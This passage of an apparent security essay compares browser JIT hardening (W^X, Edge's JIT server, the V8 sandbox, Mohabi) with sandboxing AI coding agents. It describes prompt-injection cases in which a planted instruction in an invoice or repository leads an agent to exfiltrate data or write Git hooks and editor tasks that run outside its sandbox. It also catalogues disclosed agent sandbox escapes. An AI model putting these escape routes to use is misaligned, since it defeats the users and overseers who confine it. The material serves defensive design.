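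Mozilla's decision was reasonable if we consider page switching alone, because it only hinders attackers who can already write to memory, and they had other options. But other defences, including control-flow integrity, depend on code staying unmodified, so a renderer with writable code can't rely on them. V8's later work on memory protection keys suggests that its engineers still wanted protected code and objected mainly to page switching because it was slow and left gaps in the protection.

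### Temporary permissions for agents

Like constant blinding, W^X does little against a harmful script written by an AI agent. A Python script is data that the interpreter reads, so it never needs a page that is both writable and executable.

The race window is more relevant to agents. Suppose the invoice script needs a software package, and the harness allows network access for ten seconds to download it. If that permission covers the whole sandbox, a process left running by an earlier script can use those ten seconds to send the invoices out. Shortening the period has the same weakness as shortening Firefox's window, because the leftover process can keep trying until a connection works. The harness could instead download the package itself, outside the sandbox, so the agent's code never gets network access.

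The history of W^X also suggests that agent developers should be careful about optional restrictions that slow down ordinary work. If an attacker can get around such a restriction, users will have good reason to turn it off. Limits built into the platform are more likely to last, but they have to cover the right objects. Memory permissions, for example, don't cover a file that an agent writes inside its sandbox and another program later runs outside it.

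## Files that an agent writes and other programs run

W^X doesn't restrict the bookkeeper's invoice script, because Python reads the script as data. File permissions have a similar gap. If a user runs a script directly, Linux checks whether the file has permission to execute. If the user starts Python with the script's name, the kernel treats opening the script as an ordinary read. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes how an interpreter can close this gap by checking with the kernel whether a file may run before interpreting it. This only works if the developers of each interpreter add the check and decide which of the files it reads count as code.

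Coding agents make that decision difficult. An agent has to write to the project folder to do its job, and other programs run commands from files in the same folder. Git, the version-control program that most software projects use, runs scripts called hooks at set moments, such as when a developer saves a change. A code editor may run a task from the project's settings when someone opens the folder. These programs normally run outside the agent's sandbox, with all the developer's permissions. An agent that follows a planted instruction can therefore stay within its sandbox's limits and still write a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox.

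### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have reported such faults in most well-known coding agents. Mill and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, investigated how OpenAI's Codex CLI trusts configuration files that come with a project. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind. Part 1*, describe recurring weaknesses across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

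A fault in Claude Code, CVE-2026-25725, became public in February 2026. According to OSV's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the sandbox failed to protect one settings file if the file didn't exist when Claude Code started. Code in the sandbox could create the file, and its contents could run with the user's full rights after a restart. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2.

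The largest set came in July 2026 from the company Pillar Security. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, reported seven findings:

| Product | Kind of fault | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An editor extension outside the sandbox ran part of a Python environment that the agent could change | Fixed |
| Cursor | Rules based on folder names missed some Git settings | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
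| Cursor | Hook settings in the project could start commands outside the sandbox | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI | A list of "safe" commands ignored the options that came with them | Fixed in 0.95.0, with a bounty |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Agents could reach a privileged background service | Fixed |
| Antigravity (Google) | The sandbox allowed every operation that its rules didn't list | Valid, but Google lowered the severity |
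| Antigravity (Google) | The editor trusted task settings that the agent could write | Valid, but Google lowered the severity |

In at least four of the seven, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a program outside the sandbox later acted on it. Pillar Security lists the Cursor hook fault with a severity of 8.5 out of 10.

Google considered its two faults hard to exploit because they need social engineering or a developer who trusts a repository containing planted instructions. The Next Web reported in *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* that Google did not patch the faults, and that Pillar considers trusting such a repository an everyday risk.

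Google's argument is reasonable for a project that was hostile from the start, since a developer who downloads and builds such a project runs its author's code anyway. It is weaker if the project is the developer's own and the planted text arrives later in a bug report or a software package. The developer then has good reason to trust the folder, but decided to trust it before the agent changed it.

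### Read-only configuration

In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) tested a command sandbox modelled on current products. Eight of the 74 attacks in the test suite plant a file for a program outside the sandbox, and all eight succeeded. But this sandbox let commands write anywhere in the project folder, whereas several real products now make some files there read-only.

Anthropic's Claude Code has one of the longer lists of protected files. As of October 2026, it blocks sandboxed commands from changing its own settings and hooks, shell startup files, the settings folders of two common editors, and Git's hooks and configuration. To exempt any of these paths, users have to turn off file isolation altogether. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a shorter list for Codex, with the Git folder and, where they exist, two agent configuration folders. Zed, a code editor, doesn't even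 let its agent request write access to the Git folder.

This protection makes some commands fail. For example, Git can't merge changes or switch to another version of the project if that would replace a protected file. The developer can then run the command by hand or let the agent rerun it outside the sandbox, but rerunning it there also removes all the other limits on that command. The agent also can't do legitimate work on these files, such as repairing a broken editor task.

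The protection also has to cover every tool that can write files. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, while its file-editing tools follow separate permission rules. One Claude Code mode skips permission prompts, including those for writes to the Git folder, and Anthropic tells people to use it only inside a container or virtual machine.

Settings that don't belong to the project can be stored where the agent lacks write permission. Kalendarov and colleagues found that four coding tools on Windows trusted a folder that any ordinary user could write to, so one user could get commands to run in an administrator's session. Anthropic moved its settings to a write-protected folder. Moving settings this way disrupts developers very little, but it can't protect files that other tools expect to find inside the project.

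No vendor's list of these files is complete. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives the example of a developer adding the folder that defines a project's development container to the list. Zed's developers point out that build scripts and the programs that analyse code for an editor can still run an agent's code outside the sandbox, and they call the list of such routes "almost endless".

### Files that do not exist yet

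CVE-2026-25725 involved a missing file, and missing files are harder to protect on Linux than on macOS. macOS checks each write against the sandbox's rules as it happens, so a rule can cover a path before any file exists there. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox mounts each protected path as read-only, which requires a file or folder to exist there already.

Claude Code now creates an empty, read-only placeholder at the path while a command runs, then deletes it. If something kills the session first, the placeholder stays behind. Later sessions make it read-only again, so Claude Code can't save the developer's settings there until someone deletes it. Anthropic has added a diagnostic command that finds leftover placeholders.

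Placeholders work only for paths that the sandbox's developers know in advance. Anthropic also offers a sandbox for the whole Claude Code process. On Linux, this sandbox builds its list of forbidden paths once, at launch. According to Anthropic, the list reliably covers the top of the project folder but not a repository that the agent downloads or creates later. Users therefore have to review whatever an unattended session created.

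### Approving a change before it takes effect

A sandbox can also hold a risky change until a person approves it. In Commey's prototype for macOS, the agent can't access files directly. It sends each request to a separate program, the broker, which works out exactly which file the request would affect. If other tools might run that file, the broker waits for approval.

Each approval covers one request from one agent and one particular state of the file or repository. It works once and expires after ten minutes. An earlier version of the prototype didn't tie approvals to a particular state, so after a reviewer approved a small correction, the agent could add another file to the same commit before saving it. This resembles the race in Firefox's page switching, where another thread could change the code between writing and execution.

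The prototype blocked three of the eight planted-file attacks and held the other five for review. Commey counts a held attack as unsuccessful, which assumes the reviewer will read the request and refuse it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that developers who see many prompts start approving them without reading them. NVIDIA's security testers don't want developers to be able to approve an agent's changes to agent configuration, so that developers have to edit those files themselves. For other exceptions, they want a fresh approval every time. Asking every time seems right for files that developers rarely change, but it would be tiresome for build scripts.

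Commey also measured the effect on ordinary work. The prototype completed 43 of 46 operations, with eight prompts, but only four of seven longer workflows. The three failed operations included creating a Python environment and starting another program from a script. Developers would probably mind the broken workflows much more than the delay, which was small. A request that did nothing took about 4 milliseconds, and each program that Commey measured took between 8.5 and 18.4 milliseconds longer.

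These figures come from one researcher, Commey, who wrote both the attacks and the defence. Still, Commey found eight flaws in the prototype while building and reviewing it, and seven were of the type it was meant to prevent.

### Working on a copy

Docker's *Workspace trust* describes a sandbox that gives the agent the real project folder by default, so the agent's changes appear on the developer's computer immediately. Docker recommends reviewing these changes before running anything, as if an untrusted contributor had proposed them. A Git diff helps with most of this review, but it leaves out Git hooks, which the developer has to check separately.

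The agent can instead work on a copy. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a setup in which the agent can read the original repository but cannot write to it. The agent works on a clone, and the developer fetches its commits by hand at the end of the day. Git doesn't transfer hooks or local configuration in a fetch, so these stay in the sandbox. Editor tasks and build scripts are ordinary project files, which the fetch includes if the agent has committed them, so they still need a review. *Aegis OS* (2026) uses a copy-on-write workspace, which keeps the agent's changes separate from the original files.

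A developer who works this way can't follow the changes in their usual editor as they happen, and has to merge them with any work done in the meantime. Deleting the whole sandbox also means setting it up again. NVIDIA suggests deleting it after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly for virtual machines, depending on how long setup takes.

Using a disposable copy for the invoice job has almost no downside, because the bookkeeper needs only one number and the harness can delete the script and everything else in the workspace.

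### Moving the other tools inside

If the editor and its helpers run in the same sandbox as the agent, a planted task can still run, but only with the sandbox's permissions. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole editor and every process it starts. Anthropic and OpenAI describe how to run their agents inside a development container, which an editor can also use for its own tools.

This takes more setup, and the sandbox has to be looser because tools that download packages or publish code need network access and credentials inside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container with its own restrictions turned off, a malicious project can steal anything there, including Codex's credentials.

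The developer also has to run every tool inside the sandbox, because opening the same folder even once in an editor outside it may run a planted task with full rights. Anthropic similarly warns that settings a sandboxed session writes can take effect the next time someone starts Claude Code outside the sandbox.

### How far the comparison with W^X goes

In this comparison, a file corresponds to a memory page, and the permission switch corresponds to the moment when an outside program starts treating the file as instructions. Firefox's engine had to call the operating system for every switch. An editor loads a task file without any equivalent step, so approval prompts add one.

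Docker's direct mount corresponds to the second mapping, because the agent writes to the folder from inside the sandbox while programs outside run files from it. De Mooij thought dual mapping was safe if the writable address belonged to a separate process. That works in a browser because the separate process contains the trusted compiler, but the sandbox contains an untrusted agent, so separation alone doesn't help.

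A rule about one path to a file can miss a second path to the same file, just as the permissions on one address of a dual-mapped page don't cover the other. A rule can also miss an unusually named folder that Git accepts as a repository. To handle these cases, Commey's broker checks the file itself and recognises some folders by their contents.

The comparison between memory pages and files fails because no single check determines which files count as code. A processor checks a page's permission whenever it fetches an instruction, whichever program is running, but each program has its own rules about which files it treats as instructions. The Linux documentation accordingly defines executable code "from the point of view of the interpreter". A list of protected paths can therefore go out of date whenever a developer installs a new editor extension.

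A strict file-level rule would also stop a coding agent from doing its job, because the source code it writes is supposed to run eventually. The sandbox can stop the agent from changing Git hooks, but it has to allow changes to the program the developer asked for.

Language models make the boundary even less clear. NVIDIA lists plain-text instruction files for agents among the files that need protection, because an attacker who changes one can influence the agent in later sessions. But an agent may also follow instructions in files that nobody intended as configuration. For example, the agent may follow the planted line in the invoice, even though the bookkeeper's document viewer only displays it.

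## Separating code generation from code execution

In 2017, Microsoft moved the JIT compiler in its Edge browser into a separate process, which de Mooij thought dual mapping needed. Most agents already have a similar split, because the model usually runs on a different computer from the scripts it writes. In Edge, the split blocked one way of attacking the browser but left several others open, some of which have counterparts in agents.

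### Edge's two processes

Microsoft (2017) explained that attackers build browser exploits from interchangeable stages, and that the later stages are all designed to run as ordinary machine code. An attacker who can't load machine code has to redesign those stages.

Edge used two Windows features to block such loading. Code Integrity Guard blocks libraries from loading from disk unless they carry an approved signature. Arbitrary Code Guard (ACG) prevents a process from creating new executable memory pages or making its existing code pages writable. This is stricter than W^X, which lets a page switch between writable and executable. Windows applies these rules to each process separately, so Microsoft also barred Edge's content processes from starting other processes that might have weaker rules.

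ACG would have stopped the JIT compiler too. Microsoft therefore moved the compiler of Chakra, Edge's engine at the time, into its own sandboxed process, the JIT server. The Register's *Wanna break Microsoft's Edge browser?* (2018) describes how the two processes worked together:

1. When a function needed compiling, the content process sent its bytecode to the JIT server.
2. The server compiled the bytecode into machine code.
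3. The server wrote the machine code into the content process through shared memory, and the content process ran it.

At first, Edge enforced ACG only on 64-bit desktop computers with compatible graphics drivers. It also turned off both protections if the user had certain incompatible extensions, such as some tools for typing in other scripts.

### What Project Zero found

*Bypassing Mitigations by Attacking JIT Server in Microsoft Edge* (Fratric, 2018) examined this design for Google's Project Zero. ACG stopped the content process from creating or changing executable memory, as intended, but the JIT server had several flaws. Microsoft had fixed all of them by the time Fratric published the full analysis.

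In the best-known flaw, a compromised content process could interfere with a region of memory just before the server made it executable, so that the server gave execute permission to contents the attacker had chosen. This is similar to the race in Firefox's page switching, except that the two sides were in different processes. Microsoft missed Project Zero's 90-day deadline for a fix, although the eventual fix only removed one function call.

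The server was hard to secure because it had to change the memory of a possibly hostile process at that process's request. Fratric expected any other browser with a separate JIT process to have similar problems.

Attackers could also string together fragments of the browser's own signed code, already in memory, without attacking the JIT server. This created no new code for ACG to block. Microsoft had acknowledged this limit in 2017 and relied on a third feature, Control Flow Guard, to keep execution on permitted paths. But in 2018, Control Flow Guard did not protect return addresses, which record where the program should continue after a function finishes, so an attacker could get around it by overwriting one.

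MacSurfer's *Windows 10 security* quotes Fratric's conclusion that the three features depend on each other, so ACG alone can't stop an advanced attacker. Microsoft later rebuilt Edge on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and in doing so replaced Chakra with V8.

### The interpreter is still there

Academic researchers had proposed similar designs. Lobotomy (2014) put the compiler and the compiled code in separate processes. JITGuard (2017) put the compiler in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields from the rest of the program. The JITGuard paper also showed that an attacker could alter the compiler's intermediate representation, its working version of the program during translation. The compiler would then produce malicious code without the attacker writing to any executable memory.

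*NOJITSU* (Park, Dhondt and colleagues, 2020) showed that isolating the compiler isn't enough, because the interpreter can be misused as well. The paper assumed an attacker who could already read and write the memory of SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. In its demonstration, the attacker changed data that the interpreter uses when a script calls a built-in function, which made the interpreter call an operating-system function instead. The attack needed no JIT compilation, so even a perfectly isolated compiler would not have stopped it. In a complete browser, the sandbox around the renderer would still limit what that call could do.

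Moving the interpreter to another process as well would be slow because engines switch between interpreted and compiled code function by function. Sharma and colleagues ruled out a separate process for the whole engine because the engine exchanges data with the rest of the browser so often. Park and colleagues kept everything in one process and used memory protection keys to give each part of the engine access only to the memory it needs. This slowed the engine by 5% on average, but they tested it outside a browser.

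### Turning the compiler off

In 2021, Microsoft's browser security team experimented with removing the JIT compiler in Edge's Super Duper Secure Mode. According to gHacks' *Microsoft Edge's Super Duper Secure Mode lands in Settings*, the JIT accounted for nearly 45% of the engine vulnerabilities recorded in 2019, and more than half of the attacks seen in use exploited compiler bugs. With the JIT removed, Edge could also turn on ACG without a separate server and add an Intel hardware feature that protects return addresses, which Control Flow Guard had left exposed in 2018.

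The team expected resistance within Microsoft. Norman (2022) recounts in *Introducing Enhanced Security for Microsoft Edge* that they quietly turned off the JIT for some colleagues, none of whom had noticed a change when asked weeks later. Of the users who later opted in, 84% were satisfied with the trade-offs, although people who volunteer for a security feature are probably more tolerant than most.

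Benchmarks showed a much larger effect. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Working on a Super Duper Secure Mode for Edge* reports a drop of up to 58% on Speedometer 2.0, while the slowdown in Microsoft's other tests ranged from nothing to 16.9%. Sharma and colleagues measured a 53% drop for Firefox on Speedometer 3.1. The Firefox drop is smaller than the 3.5- to 7-fold speedup from SpiderMonkey's compilers might suggest, because a web application also spends time outside the engine, for example laying out the page.

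The experiment became Edge's Enhanced Security Mode. Apple and Google offer related modes:

| Mode | What it turns off | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Edge, Enhanced Security Mode | The JIT; an interpreter runs WebAssembly | Off by default; users can choose unfamiliar sites only or all sites |
| Apple, Lockdown Mode | The JIT and, at its launch in iOS 16, WebAssembly, along with many features outside the browser | All sites except those the user excludes |
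| Android, Advanced Protection | V8's higher-level optimising compilers and WebGPU, a graphics feature | Chrome; since version 133, anyone can also turn off the compilers for individual sites |

Google's version is the mildest, because V8's simpler compilers keep running. The renderer still has to create executable memory, so Chrome can't combine this mode with a complete ban on doing so, like ACG. Companies can turn off the optimising compilers by default but allow them on the business sites their employees use every day.

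Turning off the JIT compiler seems to stop about half of the attacks. Ubergizmo (2025) cites Google's estimate that disabling the optimisers would have mitigated around 50% of exploited V8 bugs. Turning off the JIT would also have prevented 7 of the 12 exploits from 2025 in Sharma and colleagues' count.

MacRumors' *This iOS Exploit Kit Has 23 Attacks* (2026) reports that Lockdown Mode also stops Coruna, a toolkit of 23 iPhone exploits that passed from a surveillance company's customer to Russian spies and then to Chinese criminals. But Lockdown Mode restricts so much at once that we can't tell how much of this protection comes from disabling the JIT.

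### Replacing a feature with new code

WebAssembly was a problem for Edge because V8 compiles it into machine code, which ACG forbids. Microsoft could have blocked WebAssembly, as Apple did, but some websites need it. Norman's team instead wrote DrumBrake, an interpreter that runs WebAssembly without generating machine code. They expected programs with heavy calculations to run more slowly.

DrumBrake had bugs of its own. *Enhanced Insecurity Mode* describes 23 that Wang and Chen found over about a year, each of which could let an attacker run code. In some cases the interpreter calculated an index wrongly and accessed memory out of bounds. In others it failed to report an object still in use to the garbage collector, or kept executing when it should have stopped. Microsoft has fixed all 23.

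The interpreter runs only in Enhanced Security Mode, so these flaws affected users who had asked for extra protection. They don't prove that the mode made Edge less safe overall, since it also removed the JIT's bugs and added ACG. But turning off a feature reduces the code exposed to attackers only if its replacement is smaller or better tested. DrumBrake was new, while researchers had studied V8's compilers for years.

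Microsoft also plans to turn off more features without replacing them. Its roadmap for August 2026 lists Enhanced Security Mode Plus, which is still in development and is meant to let administrators restrict 3D graphics, hardware access and some network protocols (Microsoft, 2026).

### Keeping credentials outside an agent's sandbox

The equivalent of Edge's design for an agent is to put only the generated code inside the sandbox and keep the model, the harness and the credentials outside. Anthropic's hosted agents work this way, with a proxy that fetches credentials from a vault. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that credentials which never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model's creative solution.

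Suppose the bookkeeper also wants the agent to enter the invoice total in an online accounting service. The script sends its request without an access token. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the destination, adds the token and forwards the request, then passes the reply back to the script. If a planted line makes the script search the sandbox for tokens, it will not find any.

The script can still use the token without reading it. If the proxy adds the token to every request to the accounting service, a planted line could make the script delete last year's records. The proxy must therefore add the token only to permitted requests.

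*Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, by Varda, Pai and Gupta of Cloudflare, considers this decision hard to make for ordinary web requests. Cloudflare lets developers inspect and change every request that leaves its sandbox. But to filter requests safely, the proxy must determine exactly what each one would do, and any of the many headers and parameters might matter. The paper recommends giving the agent's code a small set of functions written for the purpose. For the bookkeeper, the harness could offer one function that records a total and takes only an amount and a date. With no function for deleting records, the harness wouldn't need to recognise requests to delete them.

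Separation should also slow agents down less than browsers. A JavaScript engine interacts with the page so often that a process boundary between them would slow the browser down. An agent's script may make only a few outside calls, and the model often takes seconds to write the script. A few extra milliseconds per call would rarely matter, so the harness can run in another process or on another machine.

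### Attacks through the connection

The flaws in Edge's JIT server suggest that once code generation and execution are separate, attackers will target the connection between them. In an agent, this connection carries scripts into the sandbox and brings back output, files and requests for outside services. An attacker may control everything that comes back.

The Hacker News reported in April 2026 that a fault in Terrarium, a sandbox for Python code from the AI company Cohere, let code in the sandbox reach the host process through links between JavaScript objects and run there with full administrator rights. The fault had a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Passing plain data such as text and numbers across the sandbox boundary is safer than passing live objects, which can give an attacker a path to other parts of the host program. The harness should also copy the data before checking it, so that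 code in the sandbox can't change it between the check and its use.

Permitted network connections can also leak data. Willison notes that Anthropic had overlooked a way to send files out of its sandbox through the file service on its own API. An attacker can have an account with the same provider as the user, so a script could send data to an approved address and still deliver it to the attacker's account. A proxy that adds the user's credentials should therefore reject or replace any credentials that the script supplies.

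Even a bug-free connection carries text from the sandbox to the model, such as an error message containing the instruction planted in the invoice. Separation keeps the tokens safe in this case, but it doesn't stop the model from following that instruction when it writes its next script.

The harness could limit this by accepting only a number from the finished script. An instruction in English wouldn't get through, although the number could still be wrong. But the model needs error messages to repair a failing script. The harness could return only the error type and line number, which would be enough to fix some mistakes but probably not to handle an unfamiliar invoice layout.

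### Fewer languages, packages and tools

An agent's sandbox can also leave features out, as Lockdown Mode does. Turning off the JIT would hardly slow a short JavaScript program, such as one that adds up forty invoices, but it would slow long JavaScript calculations much more.

Disabling the JIT usually only slows a web page down, but removing a package or tool an agent needs may leave it unable to finish its task. If the invoices are scanned images, for instance, the script needs text-recognition software.

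Varda and colleagues argue that restricting agents to one language does little harm. Human programmers often strongly prefer particular languages, but AI models can write any major language, and JavaScript was designed to run in a sandbox. Their platform also supports Python, but small scripts load and run more slowly there in Python than in JavaScript. The argument for a single language is convincing for short scripts that call a few prepared functions, but it is weaker for an agent that maintains an existing Python project, because the agent has to run the project's code and tests.

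Developers can partly avoid this conflict by choosing the restrictions for each job, much as Edge's balanced mode applies extra protection to unfamiliar sites. The invoice agent could have a text-recognition tool but no shell, package installer or general network access. A coding agent would need most of these, so its sandbox would have to be stronger.

The comparison with balanced mode is limited because Edge sets a site's restrictions partly by how often the user visits it. An agent can do the same job often and still receive a new document from a stranger each time, so the bookkeeper's hundredth batch of invoices should get the same restrictions as the first.

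DrumBrake shows the risk of writing a new "safe" interpreter to restore missing features. If the invoice agent needs text recognition, the harness can run an existing program in a second sandbox, with access to the scanned images but no credentials or network connection. A malicious invoice could still exploit a bug in that program, but the attacker would then control a process that holds only the invoices.

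## Sandboxes that assume the JavaScript engine will fail

The invoice agent's text-recognition program needs its own sandbox because nobody can promise that it has no bugs. Chrome's engineers came to the same view of their JavaScript engine, V8. They still fix its bugs, but since 2021 they have also been building a boundary around the memory that those bugs corrupt. V8 does keep failing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw* that on 3 September 2026 Google patched a V8 flaw that attackers were already using. It was the sixth Chrome flaw of the year that attackers exploited before a fix came out.

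In January 2026, V8's engineers described this approach as a change of goal, from making the compiler correct to containing failures at runtime. A correct compiler would be better, but proving one correct is an enormous job. Ebner's proof took about 75 lines for every line of C in a small engine. SpiderMonkey has roughly 784,000 lines, so at that rate its proof would need almost 60 million lines, and it would have to be updated whenever the engine changed.

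V8's bugs occur in many parts of the engine, but the V8 team reports that nearly all the exploited ones corrupt memory in the V8 heap, where the engine keeps a script's objects. This makes containment easier, because if the damage can't spread beyond the heap, it matters much less which part of the engine failed.

V8's engineers also considered memory tagging, a processor feature that labels pointers and memory and blocks an access if the labels differ. It catches many ordinary memory bugs. But a script can work out the labels by observing the processor's side effects, and V8 stores its pointers in a shortened form that has no room for a label.

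### Offsets instead of addresses

A pointer is a memory address stored as a number. In an engine without a sandbox, the object for a data buffer holds a pointer to the data and the data's size. Attackers alter these values to reach the rest of the renderer's memory. The V8 Sandbox is meant to prevent this.

V8 reserves one terabyte of addresses, which uses very little physical memory, and puts the heap and the buffers inside that region. Each buffer object stores an offset, the distance from the start of the region to the data, instead of a pointer. To reach the data, V8 adds the offset to the region's starting address, or base.

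The region is 2^40 bytes long, and an offset has 40 bits, so it can only be a number from 0 to 2^40 − 1. Adding any of these to the base gives an address inside the region. But the offset sits in a 64-bit field, and an attacker can fill all 64 bits. V8 therefore stores the offset in the upper 40 bits and shifts the field right by 24 places before using it, which discards the other 24. With the example base from a 2024 talk by Groß, an attacker who writes the largest possible value gets this:

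0xFFFFFFFFFFFFFFFF shifted right by 24 bits = 0xFFFFFFFFFF

0xA38000000000 + 0xFFFFFFFFFF = 0xA47FFFFFFFFF

The largest possible offset gives the address of the last byte of the region, and zero gives the base. Because the arithmetic can't produce an address outside the region, the code contains no bounds check that a faulty range analysis could remove.

An offset only limits where a buffer starts. If the size could be any 64-bit number, a buffer could start inside the region and extend over the rest of the process's memory. V8 therefore also limits the size, which in 2024 could be at most 32 GB. A buffer starting at the region's last byte could then run at most 32 GB past the end, and V8 can leave that stretch empty.

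Some objects have to stay outside the sandbox, such as the browser's own record of an image on the page. For these, the script's object stores an index into a table that is also outside the sandbox. Each table entry holds a pointer to an object and the object's type. If an attacker changes the index from 5 to 6, V8 looks up a different entry and checks its type, so the attacker may get the wrong object but can't invent an address. Operating systems similarly give a program a number for an open file instead of the file's location in memory.

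V8 also has to protect data that controls what the engine executes. An attacker who could rewrite machine code wouldn't need to corrupt pointers. Bytecode is nearly as sensitive, because altered bytecode can make the interpreter corrupt the stack. V8 keeps machine code, bytecode, and the records that describe compiled code outside the sandbox and refers to them through tables. The stack is also outside, because it holds return addresses, which the processor needs as full pointers.

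The sandbox slows typical benchmarks by about 1% or less. Turning an offset into an address takes one or two quick instructions, and a table lookup adds one memory read. Chrome has enabled the sandbox by default on 64-bit systems since about 2022, although V8's engineers still considered it unfinished.

### What counts as an escape

In V8's threat model, the attacker can change any memory inside the sandbox at any time, including while the engine's own code is using it, and can probably read memory outside the sandbox as well. Only corrupting memory outside the sandbox counts as an escape. The V8 Sandbox therefore does not protect secrets in the renderer process, and other defences must ensure that the process holds few of them.

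Sharma and colleagues, whose Mohabi project takes a different approach, count over 150 sandbox bugs by mid-2026, some of them from real attacks. The total is that high partly because the sandbox was turned on years before it was complete, and the number of new bugs has been falling.

Many of the bugs arise because code outside the sandbox relies on data from inside. In one example from V8's engineers, an object stores both its total number of properties and the number it holds directly. The engine makes a list outside the sandbox with room for the total, then fills it according to the number held directly. That number can't exceed the total in an undamaged object, but an attacker who can change either one can make the engine write past the end of the list. A single comparison of the two numbers would prevent this.

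Another bug involved deoptimisation, the return from compiled code to the interpreter. V8 stored each function's parameter count inside the sandbox and used it to calculate the size of part of the stack. A false count led the engine to use the wrong part of the stack.

The V8 team prefers bugs like these to compiler bugs. Groß's *Sandboxing V8* gives two goals for the project. Attackers should need three bugs instead of two for a full attack on Chrome, and the additional bug should be of an ordinary kind. A memory-safe language or a hardened library can catch a missing bounds check in handwritten code, but neither can help with compiler bugs.

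A single bug can still give an attacker both control of the engine and a way past the sandbox. *JS Engine Security in 2025* (Groß, 2025) describes one in the part of V8 that produces bytecode, which made the interpreter jump into the middle of an instruction sequence. Groß rated the sandbox at about version 0.95, with most design problems solved but implementation mistakes remaining. *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Jasika) reports that late that year the V8 team built a verifier that checks whether bytecode could corrupt memory outside the sandbox. Google plans to ship it where it doesn't slow Chrome down too much.

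### Breaking the boundary on purpose

The V8 Sandbox is a partial form of software fault isolation (SFI), which confines code by adding checks to its memory accesses and jumps. Researchers proposed SFI in 1993, and Firefox uses a version of it for some third-party libraries, such as those that read fonts. SFI had received little systematic testing, because most testing tools start from hostile input and look for the first memory error. An attacker trying to escape the V8 Sandbox has already caused that error and controls everything inside the sandbox.

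Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard (2025), in *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection*, built a tool that imitates this attacker. It works in four steps:

1. When someone builds V8 with the tool, it adds a call before every instruction that might read from the sandbox. It skips reads that can only involve trusted memory.
2. While V8 runs a test script, the added code checks whether each read really does go to the sandbox.
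3. If so, the tool may flip some bits of the value just before V8 reads it. Most changes are small, since V8's existing checks tend to reject large ones.
4. If a change makes V8 execute code that earlier runs had not reached, the tool saves that change and builds on it.

Bars and colleagues tested the tool only on V8's sandbox. In ten three-day runs on a machine with 192 processor cores, it found six bugs that corrupted memory outside the sandbox. For comparison, they adapted Google's own JavaScript testing tool to alter sandbox memory, and it found one of the six. Longer testing brought the total to 19. Google fixed 17 and marked the other two as duplicates.

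Several were double fetches, in which trusted code reads the same information twice and assumes it hasn't changed. One function for sorting arrays read the array's length, then read its size again to reserve memory outside the sandbox for a copy. An attacker's second thread could change the array between the two reads. V8 would then reserve too little memory and sort past the end of it. Each read looks harmless on its own, so a programmer who checks every value once can still miss the problem.

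Another bug appeared only when Bars and colleagues compiled V8 without optimisation. The source code calculated an index, stored it in the sandbox and then used it. An optimising compiler would probably keep a copy of the index in a register, out of the attacker's reach. The unoptimised build read it back from the sandbox, where the attacker could have changed it.

The security of the boundary therefore depends partly on compiler choices that the source code doesn't show. Bars and colleagues built V8 with two versions of the same compiler, released six months apart. Of about 260,000 source lines that read memory, 2.84% produced a different number of reads in the two builds. Most of those differences are probably harmless, but an engineer who updates the compiler can introduce or remove a sandbox bug without changing V8's source code.

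V8 checks only some operations and leaves most of the engine outside the sandbox, so the study doesn't show that SFI in general is weak. The same kind of test could be useful for Firefox's sandboxed libraries, which Bars and colleagues didn't test.

### Putting the whole engine inside

Mohabi, a modified Firefox that Sharma and colleagues presented in July 2026, sets its sandbox boundary further out than V8 does. All of SpiderMonkey runs inside, including the interpreters, the compilers and nearly all of the garbage collector. V8 limits which addresses the data in its heap can express, whereas Mohabi guards every instruction that writes to memory, so even a full pointer controlled by an attacker does no harm outside the sandbox.

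The sandbox is a region of 256 GB, or 2^38 bytes, that starts at a multiple of its own size. Before each write, the guard keeps the lowest 38 bits of the address, clears the rest and adds the region's base. An address already inside the region stays the same. An address elsewhere in Firefox's memory becomes one inside the region, so the write may corrupt the engine's own data but does not change the browser's.

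An attacker who could jump straight to the write would skip the guard. Mohabi prevents this by dividing code into 32-byte bundles and keeping each guard in the same bundle as the instruction it protects. Before a jump to an address calculated at run time, another guard confines the address to the sandbox and clears its last five bits, which makes it a multiple of 32. The jump can therefore only land at the start of a bundle, so execution must pass the guard before it reaches the write.

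This also stops JIT spraying, which needs a jump into the middle of an instruction. Some constants have to stay in executable memory, so the engine puts them in bundles that begin with an instruction that halts the program. Unlike constant blinding, which hides such bytes from the attacker, Mohabi leaves them readable but prevents execution from reaching them.

Returns from functions are handled similarly. The code first moves the return address from the stack to a register, because another thread could change it on the stack between the guard and the jump. To use the operating system, the engine has to call a small trusted program, the runtime, which allows only requests that can't break the sandbox.

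Separating the engine from Firefox was a large part of the work. Firefox can call about 2,250 of the engine's functions, and the engine can call as many as 15,700 of Firefox's. A program already generated most of the code that connects the two, so Sharma and colleagues changed that program to add the necessary steps. For example, the script's object for an image contains a pointer to Firefox's record of the image. In Mohabi, Firefox looks up the pointer in a table of valid pointers and checks its type before using it.

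### Checking machine code before it can run

Mohabi's compilers add the guards to the code they produce. But the compilers run inside the sandbox, where an attacker may control them, so their output could lack a guard. A separate program outside the sandbox, the validator, reads all machine code before it can run. It checks that every write has its guard, that jumps follow the rules, and that the code never calls the operating system directly.

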